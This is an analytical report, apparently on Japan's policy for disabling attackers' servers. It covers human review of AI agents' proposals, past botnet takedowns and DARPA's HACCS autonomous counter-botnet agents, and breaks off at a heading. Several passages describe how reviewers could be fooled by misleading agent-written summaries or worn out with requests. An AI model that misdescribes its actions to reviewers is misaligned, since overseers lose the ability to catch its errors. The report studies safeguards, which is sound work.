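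Another approach is to make people stop and think, for example by giving them a checklist or asking for their own judgement before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such measures to medicine and aviation. In one study it describes, people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken, but they found the most effective measures the most frustrating. But according to *AI Watchdog*, three versions of this approach failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

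A delay is probably less useful if the officer has no task to do during it, because they can spend a five-minute countdown reading email. Five minutes per server would also add about 58 hours to a review of 700 servers. It would be better to ask the officer to write down, before seeing the recommendation, who probably owns the server and what else might stop working.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

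*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic work. Officials who know that a mistake could cause a dispute with another country may therefore be more careful than the testers in Anthropic's study.

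Other differences could make officials worse at catching errors than the people in the experiment. In Bono's experiment, 2 of the 25 AI verdicts (8%) were wrong, compared with 2% in the 700-server example, so officials would have less reason to stay alert. An experiment also ends after an hour or so, whereas an official may do this work for years, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation weakens the skills people need to supervise it. Researchers in a laboratory know the right answer, but an official may never learn that a server belonged to an innocent customer, especially if the customer never finds out why it stopped.

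No published experiment seems to have tested officials who approve entry into foreign servers. Their agency could collect some evidence itself by occasionally putting proposals with known errors into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would need to remove those proposals before anyone acted on them. The test would not cover errors that nobody had thought of, but it would show whether reviewers catch closer to 80% or 20% of the planted ones.

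### What a decision file needs

Reviewers can do little with a file that gives only a server's address and a command to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the agent had asked for approval by displaying a command without its effects. A short command that starts a script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows everything inside the script. For an entry into a server, the file needs at least five items, here with invented details for the command server in the Osaka case:

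| Item | Example | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the target | The server replied to a probe at 14:05 as a command server would, and the company's infected computer contacted it at 14:10 | Whether the records are recent and come from separate sources |
| Likely owner | A hosting company abroad; its customer is unknown | Whether anyone has asked the company to act |
| Expected side effects | Two other services run on the machine, one of them unidentified | Whether either could stop working, and who would notice |
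| A way to reverse the action | The software copies every file and setting before changing it | Whether this worked on a test machine, and who is on duty to restore them |
| Expiry time | 20:00 the same day, or as soon as the address changes hands | Whether the operation can start before then |

Some entries will remain uncertain because Japanese officers need approval before they look inside a server. Writing "unknown" is more useful than a confident guess, because the reviewer can see where to ask questions. The expiry time protects against acting on an address that has been reassigned, but it should not depend entirely on a fresh reply from the server, since a working command server often doesn't answer.

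An agent that has chosen the wrong server may also describe it wrongly in the file it writes for the reviewer, and an attacker may try to influence that description. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to give reviewers harmless-looking summaries or wear them out with requests. Reviewers therefore need access to the original records, stored where the agent cannot change them. With 30 minutes per file, they will not read everything, but they can trace one or two important claims to these records.

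### Accountability and the risk of a formality

Even a reviewer who misses errors may be worth having, because a person can answer for the decision. If an operation stops a hospital's appointments, the Commission or a court can ask a named officer what they knew and why it seemed sufficient. The officer can lose their job, which gives the next officer a reason to be careful. Nobody can discipline software, and its developers did not decide to act against that particular server at that time.

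This argument assumes that the officer had a real opportunity to say no. Otherwise the signature mainly identifies someone to blame. Critics of AI in targeting often mention Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare*, which says reports suggested that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels their commanders accepted. If so, the commanders made the important decision earlier, when they set the confidence threshold.

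Fear of blame can also weaken human review. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, a commander who wrongly follows an AI recommendation can claim to have used the best tool available, while one who wrongly overrules it may look reckless. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that Australian doctrine has not yet settled what standard applies to a soldier who acts on an AI recommendation. A fairer rule would judge reviewers on whether they made the required checks, whatever they decided.

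Faster proposals also create a problem that checking individual files cannot solve. Shereshevsky argues, on theoretical grounds, that armed forces have often spared lawful targets because they could not find or attack them all. He contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. Something similar could happen with servers. An officer who reads 700 files one by one may correctly conclude that 686 of them describe attackers' machines, without asking whether the government should enter 686 machines in other countries. Someone has to decide that for the whole campaign, so it is useful for people to approve the plan even when they also approve each action.

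### Matching the review to the action

Several organisations propose reserving human review for the actions that need it most. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. The document also lists flagging irreversible actions as a way to support oversight. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on the teams that monitor company networks, describes similar schemes that match a system's autonomy to the importance of the task. It concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security operations.

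Suppose software sorts the 700 proposals by reversibility. For 560 of them, it can pause the malicious program on the server and keep a copy of everything it changes. The other 140 involve permanent deletion, shared machines or uncertain owners. Reviewers spend an hour on each of the 140 and half an hour on each of a random tenth of the 560. This takes 168 hours, compared with 350 if they spent half an hour on every proposal.

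The result depends on how well the sorting separates good proposals from bad ones. If 11 of the 14 errors are among the 140 and reviewers catch 80% of those they examine, about five wrong actions go ahead, two more than with a full review, but roughly three of the five are reversible. If errors occur at the same 2% rate in both groups, about 11 wrong actions go ahead. That is as many as with a reviewer who mostly follows the AI, though most are reversible.

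Officials could use the random sample to test the sorting before the software acts. Two or three errors among the 56 files would be a reason to stop and review the rest. Finding no errors would be weaker evidence that the sorting was accurate, since a sample of 56 would quite often contain none even if 2% of the group were sorted wrongly.

It is difficult to judge from outside whether an action can be reversed. Officials can pause a program on a server that an attacker has rented and restart it ten minutes later with no lasting effect, but the same pause on a hospital's appointment server could cause a patient to miss treatment. The software may be unable to identify which kind of server it has found.

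## How servers have been disabled so far, and what went wrong

The Japanese police do not announce individual operations, so most of what outsiders know about this work comes from abroad, mainly from police in Europe and the United States. In the operations they have described, they usually acted with the approval of a judge or prosecutor, on machines in their own country or in one whose authorities were helping. They seldom had to break into a foreign server that nobody would hand over, which is the hardest case under Japan's law. Agencies also have more reason to announce successes than failures, so the published record probably makes clean-ups look safer than they are.

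### How a remote clean-up works

Malware on an infected machine takes commands through a particular channel, often without checking who sent them. If infected machines regularly contact a command server, investigators can take over that server, or the address where the malware looks for it, and answer in its place. If the malware waits for someone to connect, investigators can send a command to each machine in turn.

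Defenders can interfere with infected machines to different degrees. A sinkhole, which is a server that receives the machines' messages and sends no commands, cuts off the attacker but leaves the malware in place. A command that makes the malware delete itself goes further, and running new software on the machine goes further still.

### Five clean-ups from 2019 to 2025

Retadup was a worm that infected Windows computers, mostly in Latin America, and used them to mine cryptocurrency. In March 2019, researchers at the antivirus company Avast found that a particular reply from the command server would make the worm delete itself. Most of the command servers were in France, so Avast proposed the method to the French Gendarmerie. Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup* describes how the researchers tested it on their own machines while the police obtained a copy of the server's disk from its hosting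 provider. A prosecutor approved the operation in July. The police then replaced the command server with one that sent the self-delete reply, and several thousand infected computers connected to it in the first second. The operation removed more than 850,000 infections without anyone considering each one individually.

Approval took about three months. The researchers worried that criminals might notice the preparations and send ransomware to hundreds of thousands of computers to make a last profit. This risk is a reason to carry out a clean-up quickly once it starts, but not a reason to approve it quickly.

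Emotet spread by email and installed other criminals' malware on the computers it infected. Investigators identified about 1.6 million computers apparently infected with Emotet between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Working with the FBI, police in other countries replaced Emotet on servers in their jurisdictions with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded the file during an update that the criminals had already programmed. The file cut the computers off from the criminals but left any other malware in place.

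The German federal police had also prepared code to uninstall Emotet, and it ran on 25 April 2021. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) puts the number of systems still infected at roughly one million. Nine days earlier, the German police had reported that more than 50,000 systems were now connecting to police servers, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The two figures may measure different things, and neither measures successful removals. The security company Malwarebytes found that the uninstaller tried to move the malware's file to another folder and failed. This mistake seems to have done no harm, because the uninstaller also deleted the settings that started Emotet, but a more serious one would have affected every machine on the same day.

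In the next case, the servers belonged to companies that ran them themselves. In early 2021 several hacking groups broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, small scripts that let them return. Microsoft announced the flaws they had used on 2 March, and owners removed thousands of the scripts, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. The FBI then obtained a warrant to remove those left by one group. According to the Justice Department, it sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete only that file. The FBI did not install Microsoft's update or look for other hacking tools, so a server could be broken into again if its owner did nothing. Breaking Defense's *Revealed* (2021) noted that the FBI had acted on private servers without warning their owners, possibly for the first time on this scale.

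In December 2023 the FBI used warrants to remove malware from hundreds of American routers in the KV botnet, which Volt Typhoon had used to hide its traffic. The FBI first tested its commands on Cisco and NetGear routers, according to The Record's *US confirms takedown of China-run botnet targeting home and office routers*. Owners could undo the FBI's changes by restarting the router, but the Justice Department warned that a restart without further precautions would leave it open to reinfection. A power cut could therefore remove the protection too.

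The clean-up of PlugX, malware that a Chinese state-backed group used for spying, was the most automated of the five. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia gained control of one of the malware's command servers. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that infected machines contacted the server from 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries over six months. Sekoia then built a website where a country's officials could log in and pre-authorise removal by selecting networks or address ranges. Whenever an infected machine in a selected range made contact, the server automatically sent the removal command and recorded it.

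The researchers offered countries two methods of removing PlugX. The countries mostly used the simpler one, which made PlugX delete itself. The other would have run new code on the computer and could also have cleaned the flash drives through which PlugX spreads. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 showed interest in removal, and ten went ahead with it. The server sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address, possibly because many computers shared an address or because some caught PlugX again from uncleaned drives.

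In the United States, the FBI needed nine successive warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 to delete PlugX. The Justice Department said that the FBI deleted it from about 4,258 computers and networks, after tests showed that the command did not affect their normal functions. According to Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*, at least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. One computer can use many addresses over time, so these figures do not show that the FBI missed 90% of the infected machines. Worldwide, Aimé and Meslay recorded 2.5 million addresses in six months, but saw at most 100,000 on any one day.

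| Operation | Authority | Scale | How automatic it was | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retadup, 2019 | French prosecutor | Over 850,000 infections removed | The server answered every infected computer that connected | Computers mostly without third-party antivirus software |
| Emotet, 2021 | Authorities in several countries | About 1.6 million infected computers identified | Computers fetched the police file in a programmed update | Other malware that Emotet had installed |
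| Exchange, 2021 | US warrant | Hundreds of web shells | The FBI sent a command to each server; how it did so is not public | The original flaw and any other hacking tools |
| KV botnet, 2023–24 | US warrants | Hundreds of routers | The FBI sent commands to each router; how it did so is not public | Routers open to reinfection after a restart |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | French prosecutor; nine US warrants; authorities elsewhere | 4,258 US computers and networks; 5,539 addresses in the ten-country campaign | Officials chose address ranges and the server did the rest | Infected flash drives |

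None of the five depended on software to judge whether a machine was harmless. An ordinary computer does not check in with the Retadup server in Retadup's own format, and software can directly check whether a web shell is at a known path. This greatly reduces the risk of false positives, which probably explains why officials were willing to let software handle so many machines. An investigator who picks out a command server from traffic records can be much less certain that it is the right target.

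### Operations in 2026

In Operation Masquerade, in April 2026, the FBI made more extensive changes to people's equipment. Russian military intelligence had altered the settings of TP-Link routers so that they looked up website names on Russian-controlled servers, which could send some users to fake login pages. The FBI sent the affected American routers commands that collected evidence, restored the proper settings and closed the hole that the attackers had used. The Justice Department said the owners lived in more than 23 states but did not say how many routers were involved. Owners can reverse the changes only deliberately, through a factory reset or the router's settings page, whereas a restart could undo the repair in the KV botnet operation.

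American officials had tried other approaches against the same Russian service. The Justice Department said that in 2024 they used the Moobot botnet's malware to copy and delete stolen files on routers, then changed the routers' firewall settings to block remote management until the owners could secure their devices. Against an earlier botnet, Cyclops Blink, they removed malware only from the devices used to control the others. The Justice Department warned owners of the other infected devices that they still had to secure them. That approach interferes with far fewer people's property, but it depends on those owners hearing the warning and acting on it.

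Sality, a botnet that dates from 2003, had no central server to seize because infected computers passed commands to one another. On 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike ran a sinkhole operation against it with the American authorities, while police in four countries acted against domains linked to it, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. At its peak the botnet gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). The operation cut the operator off from the infected computers, which still need cleaning.

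The largest operation of the year by number of devices did not clean the infected devices either. In March, American authorities disrupted the command servers of four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canada and Germany acted against the people who ran them (Justice Department, *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*). Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the botnets had compromised more than three million routers, web cameras and similar devices. Investigators used warrants to seize domains and virtual servers.

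In November, police from nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains that supported three kinds of malware. This was the latest round of Operation Endgame, a campaign begun in 2024 against the tools ransomware gangs depend on. Otto (2026) reports in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* that one of the three, Gootloader, had infected at least 25,000 computers and caused about $28.8 million in losses since 2018. Its operators spread it through hacked WordPress sites, and the police cleaned 681 of them. The seized servers also held the stolen login details of 6.4 million people, who can now change their passwords. The police would have lost this evidence if they had only sent a command to stop the servers.

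### How quickly attackers rebuilt

The share of servers disabled is evidently a poor guide to whether a botnet has stopped. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained an American court order against TrickBot, a botnet that delivered ransomware, and disabled 62 of the 69 servers it had identified. By 18 October, six days after Microsoft announced the operation, TrickBot's operators had tried to add 59 replacements, and Microsoft reported that it had disabled 58 of them. Yet Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, counted more than 140,000 further victims in 149 countries after the takedown.

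Police have carried out a longer series of takedowns against StealC, a program that steals passwords. They first acted against it and two other malware services in June 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered*). The Dutch police have watched for new StealC servers ever since. By 12 November, they and their partners had taken down 102, of which the Dutch removed 80 (Politie, 2026, *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk*). That is about five a week for 20 weeks. The criminals may have set up more servers that nobody found, and a few of the 102 may have been left over from before June. Either way, the police have had to take down StealC servers routinely since the first operation.

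The operators of the KV botnet reacted within days of the earliest warrant, which a judge signed on 6 December 2023. Between 8 and 11 December they tried to take over 2,100 NetGear devices, about a third of all the devices of that model range on the internet, SC Magazine reported, citing researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen. Lumen's *KV-botnet* interprets this as an effort to resist the FBI. The effort failed, but a related group of devices called JDY, which researchers had first seen inside the KV botnet, kept running. By June 2026 it had more than 1,500 devices and was scanning American military networks, according to Paganini's *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* (2026).

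Emotet stayed offline longest. It returned on 14 November 2021, nearly ten months after the takedown, and by early March 2022 it had about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries, according to Lumen's *What Global Network Visibility Reveals* (2022). Before the takedown it had infected about 5,500 computers a day (1.6 million in 292 days). After its return it infected about 1,100 a day (130,000 in 114 days), about a fifth as many. The comparison is rough because investigators took the first figure from the criminals' servers and Lumen took the second from the internet traffic it could see.

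Police took over Emotet's servers and also removed the malware from infected computers, so the criminals had to start again. Microsoft mainly targeted TrickBot's servers. Both cases fit the explanation that a server is easy to replace, whereas a large collection of infected machines takes months to build, though two cases cannot prove it. AI may widen this difference by making servers even faster to replace. Losing the old server would have caused little disruption to the criminal who used an AI agent to move a command server in six minutes.

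Other criminals also want infected machines. Hamid, citing a Wall Street Journal report in *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices*, writes that after the FBI took down one large botnet, rival groups rushed to take over nearly 95,000 of its devices. If this second-hand account is right, the operation changed who controlled the devices and did little to help their owners. The same could happen to the three million devices in the botnets of March 2026 unless somebody secures them.

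### Whether a temporary disruption is worth its cost

Emotet is the best example for those who think disabling servers is worthwhile. If it had gone on infecting 5,500 computers a day, it would have added about 1.6 million during the time it was offline. The real benefit was smaller, because some of those computers would have caught other malware, and criminals who had bought access from Emotet's operators could buy it elsewhere. But even a tenth of that figure would be 160,000 computers. In 2017, a single infection took down a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million, according to the Justice Department.

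Sceptics can point to StealC, where the police have to keep removing servers that the criminals can replace at little expense. No agency seems to have published what its operations cost, so outsiders cannot compare that with what the criminals spend. *The Reality of Japan's Active Cyber Defense* (Ichida, 2026) refers to an argument that a cyber operation exposes the infrastructure and software flaws it relies on, which makes them useless for later operations. This applies more to breaking into a well-defended server abroad than to a clean-up like Retadup, where the police had the hosting company's cooperation. An agency that knows only a few ways into well-defended servers might do better to save them for responding to an attack on a hospital or power grid.

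The value of a pause also depends on its timing. A three-day pause does little against a group that steals passwords all year, but it could be decisive during an election or while a power company installs a missing update. Disruption is therefore better judged case by case than in general.

In *能動的サイバー防御の実装に向けた残された論点（後編）*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Sasaki (2025) distinguishes three effects an operation can have. It can interrupt a campaign before the attacker achieves its purpose, it can wear down the attacker's stock of tools and servers if repeated, and it can change the attacker's decisions. Sasaki, who works mainly as a threat analyst at JPCERT/CC and writes in a personal capacity, considers the first effect fairly easy to assess, since one can see whether the expected damage occurred. American officials, for example, said in July 2025 that Volt Typhoon's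 campaign against critical infrastructure had failed.

Even this test is not simple, because an attacker who has not struck may be saving the attack for later. Sasaki mentions a meeting in December 2024 at which Chinese officials seemed to acknowledge the Volt Typhoon campaign, and the Americans present took this as a warning about Taiwan. If the campaign was meant to frighten, it may have succeeded even though the hackers lost their access.

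The other two effects show only in the attacker's next campaign, which may start later than expected or use different methods. Private security companies observe most of these changes. If a government keeps its operation secret, the companies' analysts will look for another cause, and nobody will learn whether the operation worked. The Japanese police's silence about individual cases therefore has a practical drawback, apart from the question of public accountability.

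Sasaki borrows four ways of judging victory from military theory: whether one side reached its goal, whether the result justified the expense, how people perceive the outcome, and whether the two sides come to share an understanding of the rules. Sasaki thinks a secret operation can be judged only by the first, and that a government that looks only at its immediate goals may drift into a war of attrition. Sasaki proposes that the government publish its general doctrine, though not every case, and tell victims at what stage it stopped a campaign. A company that knows the intruders probably never got past its outer systems can decide how much more to spend on investigation, and may be less afraid to share what it found. That seems right for large campaigns, although such an announcement would also show an attacker how much the defenders had seen.

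### When legitimate users lost service

Microsoft's action against No-IP in 2014 is the clearest public example of a takedown that harmed bystanders. No-IP, a service of the American company Vitalwerks, gives a fixed name to a device whose internet address changes. People used it to reach a home camera or an office computer, and criminals used it to let infected machines find their command servers. Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of more than 20 No-IP domains to block about 18,000 malicious names under them. The judge granted the order without hearing from Vitalwerks, and Microsoft took over the domains on 30 June.

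Microsoft meant to block the malicious names and pass on all other requests, but its systems could not handle the traffic. Vitalwerks said that about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. By those figures, Microsoft put more than 200 harmless names at risk for each malicious one. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said that it had restored service by the next morning, but Vitalwerks reported that many customers still had no connection. Vitalwerks got its domains back within days. On 9 July the two companies announced a settlement with confidential terms, and Microsoft said it regretted the inconvenience to customers.

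Vitalwerks also said that Microsoft had never asked it to remove the malicious names, and that it would have removed them if asked. If that is true, the court approved a drastic measure before anyone had tried a milder one. The judge had only Microsoft's account of the facts and of its own technical capacity. Japan's Oversight Commission will be in a similar position when the police send it a request, since the hosting company and the server's other users will not normally be there to object.

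In the second case, in 2008, the US military shut down an online forum that American commanders said extremists were using to plan attacks on US troops in Iraq. Ellen Nakashima of the Washington Post reported two years later that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up the forum to gather intelligence on extremists. The CIA had opposed the shutdown. The operation also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

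The reason the disruption spread to so many servers has never become public. The military also destroyed a source that the CIA was using. Officials who spoke to the newspaper said that the United States lost intelligence and that the extremists moved to other sites. The military knew about the CIA's interest and went ahead anyway, so better information alone would not have prevented this. Someone senior had to weigh shutting down the site against keeping it as a source, and in a similar case in Japan this would presumably fall to the National Security Council. There seems to be no public record of how the owners of the 300 servers regained service, or of anyone notifying or compensating them.

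In August 2003 an unknown author released Welchia, also known as Nachi, a worm apparently meant to repair the damage from another worm, Blaster. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's update and restarted the machine. It then sent test messages to large numbers of addresses to find more computers to repair, and these messages flooded networks. They disrupted Air Canada's check-in system, and in September the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants was down for several hours.

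Network operators recovered by blocking the test messages, cleaning their computers and installing the update themselves. The author had programmed Welchia to delete itself in 2004, but set no limit on how fast it could spread and included no way for anyone to stop it. Since nobody identified the author, the victims had no one to ask for compensation. Welchia is the only one of these cases in which software chose its own targets, a risk that AI agents also pose.

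The No-IP seizure and Welchia both failed because of the volume of traffic. Microsoft's filter and Welchia's repair might each have worked on a single machine in a laboratory. The tests that the FBI and Avast described mainly check whether a command damages the device receiving it. They are less likely to reveal that a million devices connecting at once will overload a server, or that a repair will fill a company's network with traffic. A safer method is to start with a small group of machines, wait for complaints, and expand the group only if none arrive. The address ranges in the PlugX portal would have made this easy.

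### Notice and compensation

American practice is to tell owners afterwards. In the Exchange case, the FBI planned to send emails from an official address to owners whose contact details were public, and to ask internet providers to pass the message on to the others. It used the same approach for the KV botnet, and relied on providers for PlugX and Operation Masquerade. However, an unexpected email saying the FBI has been inside the owner's server looks like a scam, and a provider can pass on a notice only if it has records of which customer had an IP address at a particular time. None of the announcements gives the share of owners who received and understood the notice.

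Notifying owners is harder still across borders. After the Emotet takedown, the FBI informed more than 20 American hosting companies, and its staff abroad informed the authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of compromised IP addresses. Many belonged to web servers whose owners did not know that criminals were using them. Those owners depended on local authorities and hosting companies to pass on the warning. The Dutch police set up a website where people could check whether their email address was among the stolen data. In the Sality case, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, is working with internet providers to find infected machines and help warn their owners.

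Warning owners in advance would let them object or point out, for example, that a clinic depends on the machine. It could also alert the attacker, which is what worried Avast. One compromise would be to contact the hosting company in confidence first, at least when there is no sign that it is helping the attacker. The company would often know how many customers share the server, which an outside investigator cannot see.

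Compensation has hardly come up in public, partly because the police have reported no damage. But damage could go unreported. If a router fails the day after a clean-up, an owner who never received the notice will probably blame its age and buy another. In the No-IP case, Vitalwerks had lawyers and reached a settlement, but its customers seem to have received only an apology. Ichida lists damage to third parties among the questions a government must consider before it strikes back. Compensating owners would require a record of each command, with the time and the address that received it, and a notice telling the owner where to claim. The PlugX server kept such a record automatically, so automation can make it easier for an owner to prove what happened.

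## Software that could disable servers by itself

The PlugX clean-up was largely automatic, but only because researchers already controlled a command server and the malware could delete itself on command. These conditions don't hold for most source servers. Software that disabled them by itself would have to find them, gain access, work out what was running and stop it without breaking anything else.

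The fullest public design for such a system came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017) invited companies and universities to bid for the work. DARPA argued that protecting military networks was not enough, because most machines in botnets were in "gray space", networks belonging to neutral third parties. It also considered responding to incidents one by one too slow and existing active defences too unpredictable. DARPA wanted a system that would work even if the owners of infected machines knew nothing about the infection and did nothing to help.

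In the announcement, "agent" means a program that moves through a network and acts there without step-by-step control. Such a program did not have to contain a language model, and in 2017 nobody would have expected it to.

### The four parts of HACCS

Suppose a web camera in a dental practice belongs to a botnet. The first part of HACCS would detect the camera's traffic and then identify the number and types of devices on the surrounding network and the software versions they run. DARPA called this fingerprinting. The software versions indicate which known flaws the network probably has, and the device types help show whether agents must leave the network alone. Bidders had to explain how they would handle shared addresses and private connections that hide what is behind them. Their systems also had to work quickly, since a botnet may attack only in short bursts.

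The second part would get the agent into the network, using only flaws that were already public. In *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)*, the programme's manager, Keromytis (2017), told bidders that 99.9% of the flaws attackers exploited had been public for more than a year, a figure from a 2015 Verizon report. Mandiant's figures for 2025 suggest that attackers now exploit flaws much sooner, but that matters less for this design because an agent needs only one old, unrepaired flaw in the practice's equipment, and hijacked routers and cameras often have several. DARPA wanted methods of entry that would not disrupt a device even if the first part had misidentified it.

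In the third part, the agent would move from its entry point towards the camera. It might enter the camera and stop the malware, or block the malware's traffic from another device, so it would sometimes enter healthy equipment. The announcement mentions other devices on the same network as useful vantage points, and a diagram in Keromytis's slides includes a printer, a smartphone and an uninfected computer alongside the infected machine. Entering such devices would be difficult to fit into Japanese law, because Article 6-2 covers computers that send or receive harmful traffic or store a harmful program, and the dentist's printer does neither.

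The fourth part, integration, would connect the other three to data sources and supply the means of stopping the malware. The contractor for this part would also evaluate the whole system from an attacker's point of view, a role DARPA called "Voice-of-the-Offense". DARPA barred that contractor from working on the other parts so that it would not be judging its own work.

### Accuracy and safety targets

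DARPA planned three phases of 16 months each, with all four parts under development from the start. The targets rose steeply:

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's internet addresses described | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy of botnet detection and fingerprinting | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Known flaws with a working method of entry | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Simulated network layouts for the agent (in phase 1, it had to move through them and take effect) | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
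| Share of the agent's code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Rules of operation | No target | Formally specified | Formally verified |
| Whole system | Attacker's view of the design | Framework for integration | Demonstration in a military exercise |

The base-rate problem also applies to an accuracy of 95%. DARPA did not define accuracy. If it means that the system flags 95% of infected networks and 5% of clean ones, and one network in a thousand is infected, then a scan of a million networks would flag 950 infected networks and 49,950 clean ones. Fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct, and agents would enter more than fifty clean networks for every infected one. Contractors might have used a stricter definition or narrowed the search first. When a bidder asked how anyone would check the 80% target, Keromytis answered that strong proposals would include a convincing evaluation plan.

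The simulations have a similar limit. Even if an agent got through all 10,000 layouts without causing harm, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That upper bound applies to real networks only if the simulated ones were a fair sample of them. Among three million devices, roughly the number in the botnets of March 2026, that rate would mean up to 900 failures.

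### Rules, proof and a way to stop

The rules of operation were meant to set in advance where an agent could go, what it could do and when it had to stop. Keromytis told bidders that neutral networks included critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, and that the rules would cover whether and how to act there. The rules could also let an agent stay for a limited time to prevent reinfection. In the KV botnet operation, restarting a router could undo the FBI's repair, which is a reason to let an agent stay. But the longer an agent stays in someone's router, the more chances it has to interfere with an update or a new device.

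Rules are of little use if the software does not follow them. Formal verification addresses this by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases someone tried, a proof can cover every case the specification describes. *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World* (Fisher, 2025) describes an earlier DARPA project that rebuilt an unmanned helicopter's software around verified components. Skilled testers tried to hack the rebuilt system and failed.

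The helicopter's engineers knew what hardware they had, but a HACCS agent would enter a network with only partial information about it. If a rule forbade the agent to touch medical devices, a proof could establish that it never acts on a device labelled as medical, but not that the fingerprinting had labelled a dentist's X-ray machine correctly. DARPA's final target also left 5% of the code unverified, without specifying which 5%. The choice matters because an error in the code that stops a program is more serious than one in the code that draws the operators' display.

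DARPA also asked for "clean termination": the agent should shut itself down properly when it had finished or had found no botnet in the network. If most flags are wrong, the agent would usually find no botnet, and if it then failed to leave, it would itself be an infection. Keromytis's slides list Welchia, the runaway repair worm of 2003, as an example of a counter-measure that was feasible in principle but "unreliable and unsafe".

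Another bidder asked whether some harm was acceptable, such as cutting an infected network's other connections. Keromytis replied that contractors should minimise side effects and measure any they could not avoid. The programme did not cover legal authority. DARPA would pass the technology to agencies with the necessary powers, which would have to decide whether they could enter a dentist's network in another country.

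Critics objected to the tools themselves. A post on the Interesting People mailing list in August 2017 pointed out that the contractors would "absolutely be engineering malware", and that others could use the same techniques for attacks. Formal proof does not prevent this, because someone who stole the methods of entry could use them without the verified rules.

### What the programme delivered

In April 2018 DARPA gave HACCS contracts to Aarno Labs ($6.5 million), Sotera Defense Solutions ($7.3 million) and Kudu Dynamics ($7.9 million), according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security* (2018). The magazine's later article *Packet Forensics pursues DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security* reports a $1.2 million contract for Packet Forensics that grew twice, by $10 million each time. ExecutiveBiz reported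 that Systems Technology and Research received $8.7 million and Arizona State University $7.5 million, both for work due to finish by April 2022. The last and smallest award, of $426,992, went to the security company Trail of Bits in January 2021, according to DARPA's *Award Notice for Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (2021).

These awards total about $59.5 million. Actual spending may have been different, because the agency does not commit a contract's full headline value at the start. For example, DARPA initially set aside only $625,000 of the $8.7 million. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) gives budgets of $15.2 million for 2018 and $19.0 million for 2019, and a request for $22.5 million for 2020.

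It is much harder to find out what the money bought. The budget document describes plans to test the agents in synthetic environments in 2019 and to evaluate their behaviour in "contained environments" in 2020. In July 2020, DARPA's acting director, Peter Highnam, told reporters that the programme was making strides (Munoz, *DARPA sees 'rich space' for advanced AI in cyber operations*). DARPA's web page for HACCS now states that the programme is complete, though it still describes the aims in the future tense. The page lists no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the contractors reached 95% accuracy or how much of the agent's code they verified.

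There seems to be no public record of anyone releasing a HACCS agent into a real botnet. Some of the technology may be in secret use, or parts of it, such as the tools for tracking botnets, may have proved more useful than the whole. The operations the FBI has since described show no sign of the technology.

The idea has survived in academic research. Yamaguchi's *Botnet Defense System* describes a Japanese design that would monitor a network for a malicious botnet, choose a strategy and release "white-hat worms". The worms would form their own botnet, which the system would direct against the malicious one. This goes further than HACCS in one respect, because the defender would build up a standing presence on other people's devices.

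### MonsterMind

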